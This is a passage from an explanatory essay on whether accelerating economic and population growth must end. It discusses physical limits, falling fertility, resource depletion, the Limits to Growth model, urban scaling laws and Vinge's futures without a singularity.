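Growth might also continue because ideas are inexhaustible. Martin Weitzman's "Recombinant Growth" (1998) models invention as combining existing ideas. Ten ideas make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950 and a thousand make 499,500, so the number of pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. Larger combinations grow faster still. A product that involves 300 yes-or-no design choices has about 10⁹⁰ possible versions, more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. But Weitzman thought that the capacity to develop possible ideas into usable ones would limit growth more than the supply of possibilities would.

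Growth can slow even while untried designs remain, because steady growth requires each new best design to beat the previous best by the same percentage. If the quality of designs follows a bell curve, one in a thousand is at least 3.1 standard deviations better than average, one in a million at least 4.8, and one in a billion at least 6.0. Each thousandfold increase in the number of designs tried then brings a smaller improvement than the last.

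The distribution of quality might instead have a much longer tail, in which designs ten times as good are always a hundred times as rare. Exponentially more searching would then give exponential growth. But testing designs takes matter and energy. If a kilogram of matter can test only so many designs a year, a civilisation expanding at the speed of light will have tested a number proportional to t⁴ by year t. The best design it has found improves as t², and the growth rate falls as 2/t. A rich supply of ideas can postpone the slowdown for a very long time, but can't prevent it unless the rate of testing per kilogram can also rise without limit.

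### A small physical sector that nobody can do without

In reply to Caplan's objection, Murphy argues that the energy used per dollar of output cannot keep falling forever. It has been falling by about 1 percent a year worldwide, which economists call decoupling. Much of the fall comes from better efficiency, but efficiency has limits. Electric motors already convert 80 to 90 percent of their energy into motion, and the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. If output grew at 2 percent a year for a thousand years on constant energy, the energy behind a dollar of output would fall from nearly 6 million joules to about 0.014 joules, enough to lift an apple a centimetre and a half.

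Murphy then supposes that the supply of physical goods stops growing when they make up half the economy, while the economy as a whole still grows tenfold per century. Physical goods fall to 5 percent of spending after 100 years and 0.5 percent after 200. Food, energy and materials become almost free. Murphy finds this ludicrous, because everyone needs these goods and nobody can produce more of them, so one rich person could buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must stop falling somewhere. If it stopped at 25 percent, the economy could double only once more after the supply of physical goods stopped growing.

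This conclusion doesn't follow. Air is vital but free because it is plentiful, so necessity alone doesn't keep a price up. Even if physical goods kept a fixed share of spending, measured growth could continue, because statistical offices calculate real growth roughly as an average over sectors, weighted by spending. If physical goods stayed at 25 percent of spending and stopped growing while everything else grew at 2.3 percent a year, real output would still grow at about 1.7 percent.

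What would stop growth is a lack of substitutes. Let P be the quantity of physical goods and N the quantity of everything else, and suppose that

Y = 1 / (0.01/P + 0.99/N).

Both start at 1, and physical goods take 1 percent of spending. Now hold P fixed and let N grow.

| N | Output Y | Physical share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 percent |
| 100 | 50 | 50 percent |
| 10,000 | 99 | 99 percent |
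| without limit | 100 | 100 percent |

A sector that was negligible at the start ends up holding back all the others, and its share of spending rises. If people could more easily substitute other goods for what it produces, growth could continue. Which case applies depends on what people want, since a film can replace a journey fairly well but nothing replaces food. The answer may change as technology offers new substitutes.

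### What the argument does for forecasts

If output per unit of matter has any limit, growth cannot accelerate forever. But this does not show when growth must slow, because estimates of the limit differ by many powers of ten. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) accepts that physical limits must eventually stop growth, but judges them "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth driven by AI this century because the economy is still so far from them.

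How long growth can last depends at least as much on its speed as on the height of the limit. The next table uses a 10,000-fold increase, which is about how much energy use would have to rise to equal the sunlight reaching the Earth, and a 10⁷⁰-fold increase, which is about how much output would have to rise to reach one present-day economy per atom in the galaxy.

| Growth | Time to grow 10,000-fold | Time to grow 10⁷⁰-fold |
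|---|---|---|
| 2 percent a year | 465 years | 8,100 years |
| 30 percent a year | 35 years | 610 years |
| doubling every year | 13 years | 230 years |
| doubling every month | 1.1 years | 19 years |

Fast-growing economies would reach the limit even sooner, because the speed of light prevents anyone from collecting the galaxy's atoms in 19 years. With only the solar system's 10⁵⁷ atoms, an economy that doubled every month would, in 16 years, produce as much per atom as the entire present-day economy.

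At 2 percent growth, the limit is thousands of years away, so it gives no reason to expect a slowdown in the coming decades. Karnofsky concludes only that the present rate cannot last another 82 centuries, and that this century is therefore probably among the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be. He says the present rate might end in stagnation, explosion or collapse, and the calculation about atoms doesn't show which is most likely.

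Distant limits affect a hyperbola even less, as with von Foerster's curve. A ceiling at 10,000 times the output of 2019 would leave Roodman's median curve almost unchanged until its final year, so anyone who expects growth to depart from the curve sooner must identify a cause that takes effect earlier.

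## How population growth slowed

World population stopped following a hyperbola because women began to have fewer children. Its growth rate peaked at about 2.1 percent a year in the 1960s (estimates of the exact year differ) and has since fallen to about 0.8 percent. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which reprints United Nations figures, gives 8.30 billion people for the middle of 2026, up from about 3.5 billion in 1967. The world now adds some 70 million people a year, roughly as many as in 1967, although its population has more than doubled.

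In the 1960s, women had more than five children on average. They now have about 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The replacement rate, at which each generation is as large as the one before, is about 2.1.

People live longer than they did in the 1960s, so rising deaths did not cause the slowdown. Even the COVID-19 pandemic, with some 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021, offset only about eleven weeks of population growth at the present rate.

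Population keeps growing for decades after fertility falls, because the large generations born earlier are still having children. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* attributes most of the remaining growth to this momentum. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024*, still the latest edition in October 2026, projects that population will peak in 2084 at just under 10.3 billion. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2019 edition projected that population would still be growing in 2100. The 2024 edition puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from about 30 percent in estimates a decade earlier.

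Some economists expect world population to peak much sooner. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde of the University of Pennsylvania and Patrick Norrick of Northwestern University think world fertility is probably already below replacement, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) gives their date for the peak as 2056. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) has fertility dropping below 2.1 births per woman only around 2050. Neither forecast has population growth accelerating again.

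### Why families became smaller

The demographic transition is the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, and population grows quickly until birth rates follow. In England, life expectancy rose from 33 to 40 years between the 1740s and the 1840s, but fertility kept rising until 1871. Annual births per thousand women of childbearing age then fell from 154 in the 1870s to 109 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

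One explanation is that parents need fewer births when they expect more of their children to survive. This must be part of the reason, but the English delay of more than a century suggests that it isn't the only one. It also can't account for an end to growth, which requires people to want fewer surviving children. Parents who want four surviving children, and no longer lose any, will have four births instead of six or seven, but the population will still double every generation.

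Economists have suggested several reasons why people might have fewer children as they get richer. Higher wages for women make it more expensive to leave work to raise a child. In poor farming societies, children work for their parents and support them in old age, whereas in rich societies most of the money goes from parents to children. Schooling may also become so valuable that parents would rather educate two children well than raise five without an education.

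Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, built this last idea into a model that covers the Malthusian era to the present. Each parent divides a fixed amount of time between work and children, and has to earn enough to survive before spending any time on children. Each child has only one parent, so the population stays constant when each parent has one child.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a parent who is not short of money spends 30 percent of their time on children, and that raising a child without schooling takes 15 percent. A poor parent who must work 85 percent of the time to survive has time for one child. If better technology raises pay by about a fifth, survival takes only 70 percent of the time, so the parent can raise two children and the population doubles every generation. Further rises in pay don't change the number of children, because the pay lost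 for each hour spent on them rises as fast as the parent's income. But if schooling becomes worthwhile and doubles the time each child takes, the parent goes back to having one child.

In the model, schooling becomes worthwhile when technology changes quickly. Galor and Weil took this idea from Theodore Schultz, an economist who studied farming. Children can learn all they need by watching their parents if methods stay the same for generations. When methods keep changing, parents' knowledge goes out of date and the ability to judge new methods becomes valuable. Educated children then speed up technological change, which makes schooling even more valuable.

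The history of schooling fits this account fairly well. People born in England and Wales between 1801 and 1805 had 2.3 years of schooling on average, those born in the mid-1850s had 5.2, and those born around 1900 had 9.1. Births fell steeply during the same period. But women's wages and life expectancy also changed as England grew richer, so the timing alone isn't enough to distinguish schooling from the other possible explanations.

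The recent decline is harder to explain. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick studied 236 countries since 1950 and separated a component of fertility common to all of them from each country's own trend. The common component peaked in 1978. Fertility is now driven down by the national trends, which are negative in 219 countries and levelling off in none. The two economists were surprised that most of the fall has come outside the rich countries, and among women with little money or schooling. They conclude that none of the usual mechanisms accounts for this pattern, and conjecture that modern life in general makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

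That conjecture is rather vague, and it doesn't rule out schooling. In earlier modelling, described in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic winter is coming*, Fernández-Villaverde found a strong relationship between falling fertility and rising education. The economist Tyler Cowen, who runs Marginal Revolution, suspects that birth control matters more than the abstract suggests, because many women took a long time to get real access to it. Contraception surely made it easier to have a small family. But half a century before the contraceptive pill, English births fell by almost a third, so a large decline didn't require modern methods.

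### What changed in the equation

In Malthus's model, population grows to absorb any extra output. Galor and Weil's figures show this link weakening in Western Europe. Population growth accounted for two-thirds of the growth in output between 1500 and 1820, 40 percent between 1820 and 1870, and 20 percent between 1929 and 1990. The rest was growth in income per person.

Call this share s, and put it into Kremer's model of population and ideas, where output is A L^α and technology grows at the rate cL. Output then grows at cL plus α times population growth. If population growth is s times output growth, it follows that

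dL/dt = [s / (1 − αs)] c L².

With s = 1 this is Kremer's original hyperbola. The table shows how the strength of the feedback falls with s when α is 2/3.

| Share of output growth going into population | Period in Western Europe | Feedback, as a multiple of c |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | Malthus's theory | 3.0 |
| 67 percent | 1500–1820 | 1.2 |
| 40 percent | 1820–1870 | 0.55 |
| 20 percent | 1929–1990 | 0.23 |

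The table is only illustrative, because Europe exchanged people and ideas with the rest of the world, and better education may have raised c.

The feedback exponent is still 2 in every row. If s had dropped to 20 percent and stayed there, population would still reach infinity in finite time, but much later. To prevent that, the feedback has to keep weakening, at a faster rate than the population was growing when the weakening began.

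World population seems to have met this condition. In 1967 the growth rate came to about 0.6 percentage points for every billion people alive. It is now 0.1 points per billion, a decline of about 3 percent a year, compared with an initial growth rate of 2.1 percent. If the feedback went on weakening at that pace, population would level off at about 11 billion. If it had weakened by only 1.5 percent a year, population would have reached infinity around 2050. (Both results come from fitting a smooth decline to two points, so they illustrate the condition and don't forecast anything.)

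Population growth slowed while people were getting richer, although food and space might have limited the population eventually. Today the poorest countries have the fastest population growth, and many rich countries have almost none. A logistic curve describes a different kind of slowdown, in which crowding leaves less for each person and growth slows because people are worse off. Malthus expected hunger and disease to limit numbers, or poverty to make people marry later.

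### The peoplo-stat and population policy

Von Foerster and colleagues had argued that people could stop the growth themselves rather than wait for an outside force to do it. Their "peoplo-stat" would hold the annual birth rate at one divided by the average life span, or one birth a year for every 70 people if the average life span is 70 years. They thought finding a way to keep the population at a chosen size mattered more than which size the world chose. In 1960, keeping it steady meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They listed measures that others had suggested, including laws, heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and the loss of tax deductions. They also expected the task to get harder, because the gap between births and deaths was widening.

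Average family size has since fallen almost to the level they wanted, mostly without such measures. China made the largest attempt at compulsion, with a rule from about 1980 that limited most couples to one child. By then, its fertility had already fallen from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to below three. The government had applied pressure during that fall too, by campaigning throughout the 1970s for later marriage and smaller families.

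Other countries' experience suggests that China's fertility would have fallen a long way even without the one-child rule. In Mexico, which never had such a limit, the average fell from seven children per woman in 1970 to about two in 2014 and 1.6 in 2023, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. In United Nations figures from 2019, China's average was 1.7, compared with 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. China allowed all couples to have two children from 2016, but births still fell. The rule probably sped up the decline and caused a great deal of suffering, but the comparison can't show how many births it prevented.

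The actual decline also doesn't correct errors in both directions, as a thermostat does. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find nothing in an economy that pushes fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman. They add that a small change in behaviour can move fertility a long way, since children come in whole numbers. If half of all women have one child fewer, fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3. With generations 30 years apart, a population with fertility of 1.8 eventually shrinks by about 0.5 percent a year, and one with fertility of 1.3 by about 1.6 percent.

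Population growth has also slowed very unevenly. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* reports that the populations of 63 countries and territories have already begun to shrink, while 126 will probably keep growing until at least 2054.

### Curves that bend before the singularity

Some physicists have described the slowdown without modelling births. In Sergei Kapitza's curve, population doubles once more after the critical date and then levels off. He tied the constant τ, which sets how gradual the change is, to the length of a human life. He first expected the yearly increase to peak around 2007, then moved the date to 2000 after the peak had passed. The population was about six billion in 2000, so the curve would level off near 12 billion, above the peak the United Nations projects, and would never decline.

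Yakovenko fitted data from 10,000 BC to 2023 with the equation

dN/dt = N/T + N²/C.

While population is small, the first term dominates and growth is roughly exponential. The second term gradually takes over, and growth becomes hyperbolic. Until about 1700 the data follow a slow version of this curve, with T at 2,800 years. If growth had stayed on that curve, the world would now have only about 0.8 billion people, and the critical date would be the year 3130. Around 1700 the data switch to a version with C about a quarter as large, which moves the critical date to 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

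He showed the later slowdown by plotting 1/N, where N is the population. When growth is hyperbolic, 1/N falls in a straight line. The plot stays straight until about 2000, then bends away before reaching zero. Like any check against population totals, it shows the slowdown late. The growth rate had stopped rising more than thirty years earlier.

Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's curve because the straight line for 1/N reaches zero in 2030, not in 2000 or 2007. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Kapitza's curve starts to bend well before its critical date, so a straight line drawn through it reaches zero after that date. With a critical date of 2007 and τ at 40 years, a line through the curve's values of 1/N for 1700 and 2000 reaches zero around 2031.

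Yakovenko does propose a cause for the acceleration, a feedback like Kremer's between population and the build-up of knowledge, technology and infrastructure. He measures this build-up after 1700 by the excess carbon dioxide in the air, which rose by about 18 parts per million for each extra billion people until 2000. Population and carbon dioxide were closely correlated, but any two quantities that accelerated together over those centuries would show a similar correlation, so it doesn't establish that fuel drove population growth.

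His account of the slowdown is much weaker. The formula he uses to round off the singularity comes from quantum physics, where it describes two curves that approach each other without crossing. In a second derivation, a hidden "control variable" reverses the effect of population on its own growth, and he suggests that this variable might again be carbon dioxide. He likens the resulting turn to the end of the demographic transition, when birth rates fall, but neither derivation models births or explains why women would have fewer children. On his website, *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, last updated in February 2026, he still announces a peak in 2030.

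Kapitza and Yakovenko modify a curve that would otherwise go to infinity, while Galor and Weil derive the slowdown from parents' choices. Galor and Weil's model also has limits, since it gives no date for the slowdown and ends with moderate population growth rather than decline. But researchers can test its proposed cause separately by checking whether fertility falls when the return to schooling rises.

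### Fewer people and fewer ideas

Scott Alexander argued in his 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled" that if a growing population sped up technology, slower population growth should remove part of that acceleration. In his account, the loop between people and ideas broke around 1960, when extra wealth stopped producing extra people. Technology could keep improving after that, but without the same acceleration.

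Population may also shrink, which has a stronger effect. *The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones 2022) assumes that knowledge grows in proportion to the number of people, and that this number falls at a steady rate η. If income per head is now growing at rate g, it eventually levels off at e^(g/η) times its present level. With both rates at 1 percent a year, people end up about 2.7 times as rich as today, while the population falls towards zero. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet".

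Growth ends in this model because a shrinking population has only a finite number of person-years left to live. A population shrinking by 1 percent a year will live only as many more person-years in total as today's population would live in a century at constant size. If each person-year improves knowledge by a fixed percentage, the total improvement is finite. A constant population would keep adding to knowledge forever.

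The prospects are worse if ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows. Using estimates of how quickly this happens, Jones calculates that income would end up only 60 to 90 percent above its present level. Under this assumption, a constant population would still grow richer without limit, though more and more slowly.

Jones argues that inherited machinery would not keep raising incomes as the population shrinks, because machines wear out by at least 3 to 5 percent a year while populations shrink by perhaps 1 percent. Land lasts, so each person would have more of it, but he doubts that a single person who owned the whole Earth would be extremely rich.

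A better objection is that the number of researchers doesn't have to rise and fall with the population. In another paper, quoted in For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, Jones points out that poverty in China and India and barriers against women have kept talented people out of research, and that artificial intelligence may supplement or replace researchers. Bringing more of these people into research could offset a falling population for a long time, but not forever, because the share of people doing research can't exceed 100 percent.

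The population might also start growing again. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox Jews, who have had more than seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group with seven children per woman made up 1 percent of a population, and everyone else had 1.3, the group would outnumber the rest within three generations. For that to happen, its children would have to stay in the group and keep having large families.

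## Depletion, innovation and catastrophe

Population growth slowed because people chose smaller families as they got richer. Growth can also end because it uses up or damages what it depends on. New technology may postpone this, and a war or an epidemic may interrupt growth at any time. If the feedback that accelerates growth survives, growth resumes and the singularity only comes later.

### How a finite stock turns growth into decline

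A population limited by a yearly flow, such as the harvest from a field, can stay at its limit, but production that uses up a stock, such as an oil field or a mine, must eventually fall.

Suppose that a mine holds 250 years' supply at the present rate of use, and that use grows at the rate

g = 0.06r − 0.03

where r is the share of the ore still in the ground. Miners take the easiest ore first, so the return on their effort falls with r, while their machinery wears out by 3 percent a year regardless. Use starts by growing at 3 percent a year and stops growing when half the ore has gone, at about 2.9 times its starting level. But people are then emptying the mine almost three times as fast as at the start, so r keeps falling and growth turns negative.

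As with other limits, the size of the stock matters less the faster use grows. If use could keep growing at 3 percent a year until the stock ran out, a supply that would last 250 years at the initial rate of use would last 71 years, and one twice as large would last 92. Under hyperbolic growth with Roodman's feedback exponent of 1.55, also starting at 3 percent, the smaller stock would last 51 years and the larger one about 56, both running out before the critical date in year 61.

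A finite stock doesn't rule out every singularity, though. If p is above 2, use rises so abruptly at the end that the total used before the critical date is finite. With p = 3 and growth of 3 percent today, use becomes infinite after 17 years, but the total used by then equals only 33 years of use at today's rate.

The size of a stock also depends on technology. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. It peaked in 1970 and had fallen by about half by 2008. Hubbert's reasoning was sound for a fixed stock, but drillers then enlarged the stock by learning to extract oil from shale. By 2018 production had passed its old peak.

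### The Limits to Growth

The best-known model of depletion comes from "The Limits to Growth" (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They wrote the book for the Club of Rome, an association of scientists, industrialists and officials. Their computer model, World3, simulates population, industrial capital, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

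Two feedback loops drive growth in World3. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output to invest in further factories. Each loop alone would give exponential growth, so the model has no singularity. Other loops work against growth. As resources run down, industry has to put more of its capital into extracting them, which leaves less to replace worn-out machinery. Once investment falls below wear and tear, the industrial base shrinks, and farming shrinks too because it relies on industry for fertiliser and equipment. Pollution also lowers harvests and shortens lives.

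Delays make these declines steeper. Pollutants take years to move through soil, water and food chains, and a population keeps growing for some time after its birth rate falls. In the book's example, if the world had started to cut its use of the insecticide DDT in 1970, the amount in fish would have kept rising for more than ten years. A society that reacts only when it sees damage will already have caused further damage that has yet to appear, so it overshoots the level it could have sustained.

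| Run of the model | What the modellers assumed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard run | No major change in behaviour | Costlier resources bring industry down, then food and population |
| Doubled resources | Twice the initial stock | Industry grows for longer, and pollution causes the collapse |
| Technology | Recycling, pollution control, higher yields and perfect birth control | Growth still ends before 2100 |
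| Stabilised world | Births equal to deaths from 1975, investment later held to replacement, and better technology | Population and output level off |

The same stabilising policies failed in the model if they began in 2000 instead of 1975. By then population and capital had grown too large for the remaining resources.

Economists objected that World3 had no prices. Robert Solow, who had built the standard model of economic growth, argued in "Is the End of the World at Hand?" (1973) that a resource becomes more expensive as it gets scarcer. People then use less of it, look for more, and switch to substitutes long before it runs out. Critics at the University of Sussex added steady technical progress to the parts of World3 that lacked it, and found that this postponed the collapses indefinitely.

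The modellers replied that World3 already included the adjustments that prices are supposed to bring about, such as moving capital to where there is a shortage. It left out prices themselves, and with them the time markets take to respond. The modellers also pointed out that new technology requires capital and takes years to install, so it may arrive too late even if it works.

The economists' objection is strong for minerals. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in real terms ten years later. All five were, although the world's population had grown by about 800 million. Simon would have lost with many other starting dates, however. The objection is much weaker for pollution, because nobody owns the atmosphere, so nobody charges for emitting carbon dioxide into it unless a government intervenes. Solow himself saw this as a failure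 of the price system and recommended taxing pollution.

### What fifty years of data can test

Gaya Herrington compared four runs of World3 with data in "Update to Limits to Growth" (2021). Earlier comparisons had found that the standard run matched best. Herrington found the closest matches in the run with doubled resources and the run with very rapid technical progress, and the worst match in the run where the world stabilises. In both of the closest runs, growth in industry, food and welfare stops within about a decade of her study, but collapse follows only in the run with doubled resources.

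This is weaker support for a collapse than it may seem. Herrington notes that the four runs differ little before 2020, so it is hard to tell them apart using data up to then. The data mostly confirm that the model grows at about the right speed during its growth phase. The damping that causes the collapse is still small in that period, so a model without it might fit just as well.

In "Recalibration of Limits to Growth" (2023), Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's constants to match data up to 2022 as closely as possible. The recalibrated model still produced overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks higher and a few years later than in the standard run. So the collapse doesn't depend on the exact numbers chosen in 1972, though it still depends on the equations, which the recalibration didn't change. If the Sussex critics were right that the equations leave out technical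 progress, adjusting the constants doesn't correct that omission.

The next ten years will be a much better test, because if industrial output per head keeps rising until the late 2030s, both runs that Herrington favoured will have failed.

### Explosive growth that destroys its own resources

Roodman added depletion to a model whose growth accelerates. Output Y depends on technology A, capital K, population P, education and skills H, and natural resources R:

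Y = A K^0.3 P^0.3 H^0.3 R^0.1

Some of the output goes back into technology, capital, population and skills, and this feedback makes the model explode. If R stays fixed, doubling capital, labour and skill raises output by only 87 percent. This slows growth but doesn't prevent the explosion, because technology improves as well.

He then let the economy use up its resources:

dR/dt = 0.001R − 0.01Y

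The first term is natural renewal, mainly by sunlight, and the second is damage from production. Renewal exceeds damage until output passes a tenth of R, and the slow build-up of resources in that period brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. During the take-off, damage exceeds renewal, so resources plummet and output soon falls to zero.

The end is so sudden because the exponent on R is only 0.1. With the other inputs unchanged, destroying half of the resources lowers output by only 7 percent, and destroying 99 percent lowers it by 37 percent. Production and the damage it causes therefore continue at nearly the full rate until almost no resources are left.

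The collapse also depends on each unit of output doing a fixed amount of damage. Roodman's general equations allow technology to change how much output adds to each input, but he set this effect to zero for resources. If technology reduced the damage per unit as fast as output rose, total damage would stay constant, and renewal could keep up with it. Roodman also notes that the model ignores how people respond to changing circumstances, for instance by switching to clean energy and using it to purify water and store carbon. He hopes the scenario is unrealistic and takes it only as a sign that accelerating growth is unstable.

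A mathematical model can reproduce the long acceleration of past growth without ever reaching infinity, so the infinity in simpler versions is no reason to reject all models of accelerating growth.

### A carrying capacity that people create or destroy

Roodman's resources respond to output immediately. Yukalov, Yukalova and Sornette (2009), in *Punctuated Evolution due to Delayed Carrying Capacity*, studied the effect of a delay. In their model, the carrying capacity K depends on the population at a time τ earlier:

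K(t) = A + B N(t − τ)

Nature provides A. The constant B is positive if people add to the capacity, for example by improving land, and negative if they destroy it. In suitable units, and with individuals competing for what there is, population follows

dx/dt = x − x² / (a + b x(t − τ)).

Here b measures how much each person alive one delay ago changes the number of people the environment can support now. If b is −2, each of them has reduced that number by two. The table gives the outcomes when this capacity is positive at the start.

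| Value of b | Delay | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | any | Growth without limit, in steps, and exponential on average |
| between 0 and 1 | any | Population approaches a/(1 − b) in steps |
| between −1 and 0 | any | It jumps above and below a/(1 − b), then settles there |
| below −1 | shorter than τ₀ | It oscillates, with swings that die away |
| below −1 | longer than τ₀ | The swings grow until the population dies out |

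The critical delay is

τ₀ = arccos(1/b) / √(b² − 1).

The unit of time is one divided by the growth rate without crowding, which is 50 years if that rate is 2 percent a year. The critical delay is then about 60 years at b = −2, nearly 300 years with milder destruction at b = −1.1, and 18 years at b = −5.

Suppose a is 3 and b is −2. The population could remain at 1 forever. But if it ever reaches 1.5, the capacity will be zero one delay later, and everyone dies. Nothing looks wrong when the population passes 1.5, because the capacity at that moment reflects an earlier and smaller population.

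Even the most creative population in the table doesn't reach a singularity, because its capacity rises only in proportion to its past size. Yukalov and colleagues find singularities when cooperation outweighs competition, which changes the sign of the second term. Some other regimes are hard to interpret. For example, if the capacity is negative at the start, the crowding term speeds up growth, and a population that has destroyed its habitat can grow to infinity. *Selected Topics of Social Physics* (2023) restates the model and reports that a competing population which doesn't add to its capacity stays bounded, though a bounded population can still go extinct.

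Whether the population levels off or collapses in these models depends on a single assumption about whether overshoot damages the limit itself faster than the limit can recover or people can respond. If the limit stays intact, a late response causes some hardship before the population returns to a sustainable level, but if overshoot destroys the limit, there may be no sustainable level to return to.

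*The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, by the economists James Brander and Scott Taylor, shows how the speed at which a resource recovers can determine whether a population crashes. In their model, islanders live partly off a forest that regrows. The palms on Easter Island took decades to mature, and with such slow growth the modelled population rises to about 10,000 and then crashes. With the faster-growing palms of other Polynesian islands, it levels off smoothly. Brander and Taylor grant that economists tend to doubt warnings of such a crash because living standards have kept rising. But they argue that archaeology shows the sequence of growth, damage and decline was more common than people used to think.

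The best-known example, the population crash on Easter Island in the 1600s, probably didn't happen as told. In 2024, geneticists who sequenced the genomes of 15 past islanders found no trace of it. The model may still be right about what slow regrowth would do.

A delay can be social as well as physical. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, divide a society into commoners and elites who share a stock of accumulated wealth. When natural resources begin to run out, the elites can live off this wealth for longer than the commoners, so the people with the most power to change course go hungry last.

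### Cities and the demand for faster innovation

Innovation appears in the economists' objection as a remedy for depletion. Luís Bettencourt, José Lobo, Dirk Helbing, Christian Kühnert and Geoffrey West gave it a more precise role in "Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities" (2007). They compared cities of different sizes within the same country and found that many quantities follow a power of the population:

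Y = Y₀ N^β

| Quantity | Exponent β | Change per resident when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| New patents, United States | 1.27 | 21 percent more |
| Total wages, United States | 1.12 | 9 percent more |
| Housing, United States | 1.00 | none |
| Road surface, Germany | 0.83 | 11 percent less |
| Petrol stations, United States | 0.77 | 15 percent fewer |

Quantities that come from people meeting one another, such as wages, patents and serious crime, tend to have exponents above 1, while infrastructure tends to have exponents below 1 because residents share it.

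To get from this pattern to growth, they assumed that a city spends what it produces on keeping its residents and on adding new ones. If u is the yearly upkeep of a resident and c is the cost of adding one, then Y₀N^β = uN + c dN/dt, and therefore

dN/dt = (Y₀/c) N^β − (u/c) N.

Here β is the feedback exponent, and upkeep is a loss proportional to size. If β is below 1, growth stops at the size where upkeep uses all production. If β is above 1, a city large enough to more than cover its upkeep grows toward a singularity. For example, if β is 1.15, production adds 5 percent a year at first, and upkeep removes 2 percent a year, the singularity is 170 years away.

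No city can become infinitely large, and Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that a city on this path would run short of resources and then stagnate or collapse. A major innovation can prevent this by changing the model's constants and starting a new cycle of growth. But a bigger city would reach the singularity sooner, so they argued that growth can continue only if major innovations arrive at ever shorter intervals. As evidence, they showed bursts of accelerating growth in New York's population since 1790, with later bursts shorter than earlier ones.

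### Whether innovation removes the singularity

An innovation postpones the singularity only if it makes a city of a given size grow more slowly than before. Without upkeep, if a city is 100 years from its singularity and β is 1.15, its population grows tenfold in the first 29 years. If an innovation then leaves Y₀/c unchanged, the singularity is still 71 years away.

If each innovation lowers Y₀/c by 15 percent, the next tenfold increase takes 24 years, the one after that 20, and so on. Infinitely many innovations must then occur within 175 years. The singularity in population comes 75 years later than before, and the pace of innovation now has a singularity on the same date. This meets Ord's two conditions, since the intervals have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one. The intervals stop shrinking only if every innovation lowers Y₀/c by at least 29 percent, in which case growth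 over many cycles is no faster than exponential.

In the equation, an innovation that makes people more productive raises Y₀, which brings the singularity closer. Innovations that postpone it make residents less productive or more expensive to add, which few people would call progress. Bettencourt and colleagues say that an innovation helps by opening up a new resource when the old one is running out. But the equation contains no resource, so it can't show when the old one runs out or how much a new one helps.

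The argument therefore makes continued growth depend on ever-faster innovation, but doesn't show how innovation could keep up. If people need some minimum time to develop and spread a major technology, the innovations must eventually come too late. Growth may then just slow down rather than end in collapse, as the history of large cities suggests. The equation predicts that New York, as the largest American city, should be among the fastest-growing, but its population only rose from 7.9 million in 1950 to 8.8 million in 2020. Migration, housing and planning rules affect a city's growth at least as much as its spare output does.

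Researchers also dispute the exponents. Bettencourt and colleagues used metropolitan areas where they could, since these include the suburbs from which people commute. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues, in "Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws" (2015), drew the boundaries of English and Welsh cities in thousands of ways, using different thresholds for population density and commuting. Most quantities rose roughly in proportion to population wherever the boundaries lay. Where the exponent differed from 1, it varied considerably with the boundaries.

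This matters more than most arguments over measurement, because the models predict exponential growth when β = 1 and a singularity when β is greater than 1. If β is 1, innovation doesn't have to keep getting faster.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in "Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies" (2011) that a power law appears to fit city totals very well because big cities have more of everything. Income per resident varies a great deal between cities of the same size, and in the American data a logarithm describes its rise with population about as well as a power law does. A logarithm would make growth proportional to N log N, the borderline case that has no singularity, so the data don't settle whether the growth leads to one.

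### Vinge's futures without a singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularize the word "singularity". He used it to mean the creation of minds that surpass humans in every way, not an infinity in an equation, and thought that events after their creation would be unimaginable to us. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But he thought planning beyond the next fifty years makes sense only if it does not happen, so he described some futures without it.

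They begin with an "Age of Failed Dreams", in which nobody works out how to write the software. Large automation projects fail spectacularly, so customers stop wanting faster computers and manufacturers stop developing them. Moore's law ends even though no physical barrier prevents further progress. One of his symptoms, that writing software remains a job for software engineers, already looks dated. But a feedback loop that depends on sales can still stop when buyers lose interest, without any disaster or shortage.

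Vinge then sketched three long-term paths, which he drew as graphs of technology against population:

- In "A Return to MADness", countries go back to mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which each side can destroy the other. He thought environmental stress could make this a very plausible way for civilisation to end. He recalled that between 1970 and 1990 tens of thousands of nuclear weapons might have gone off within days, perhaps without anyone having decided on war.
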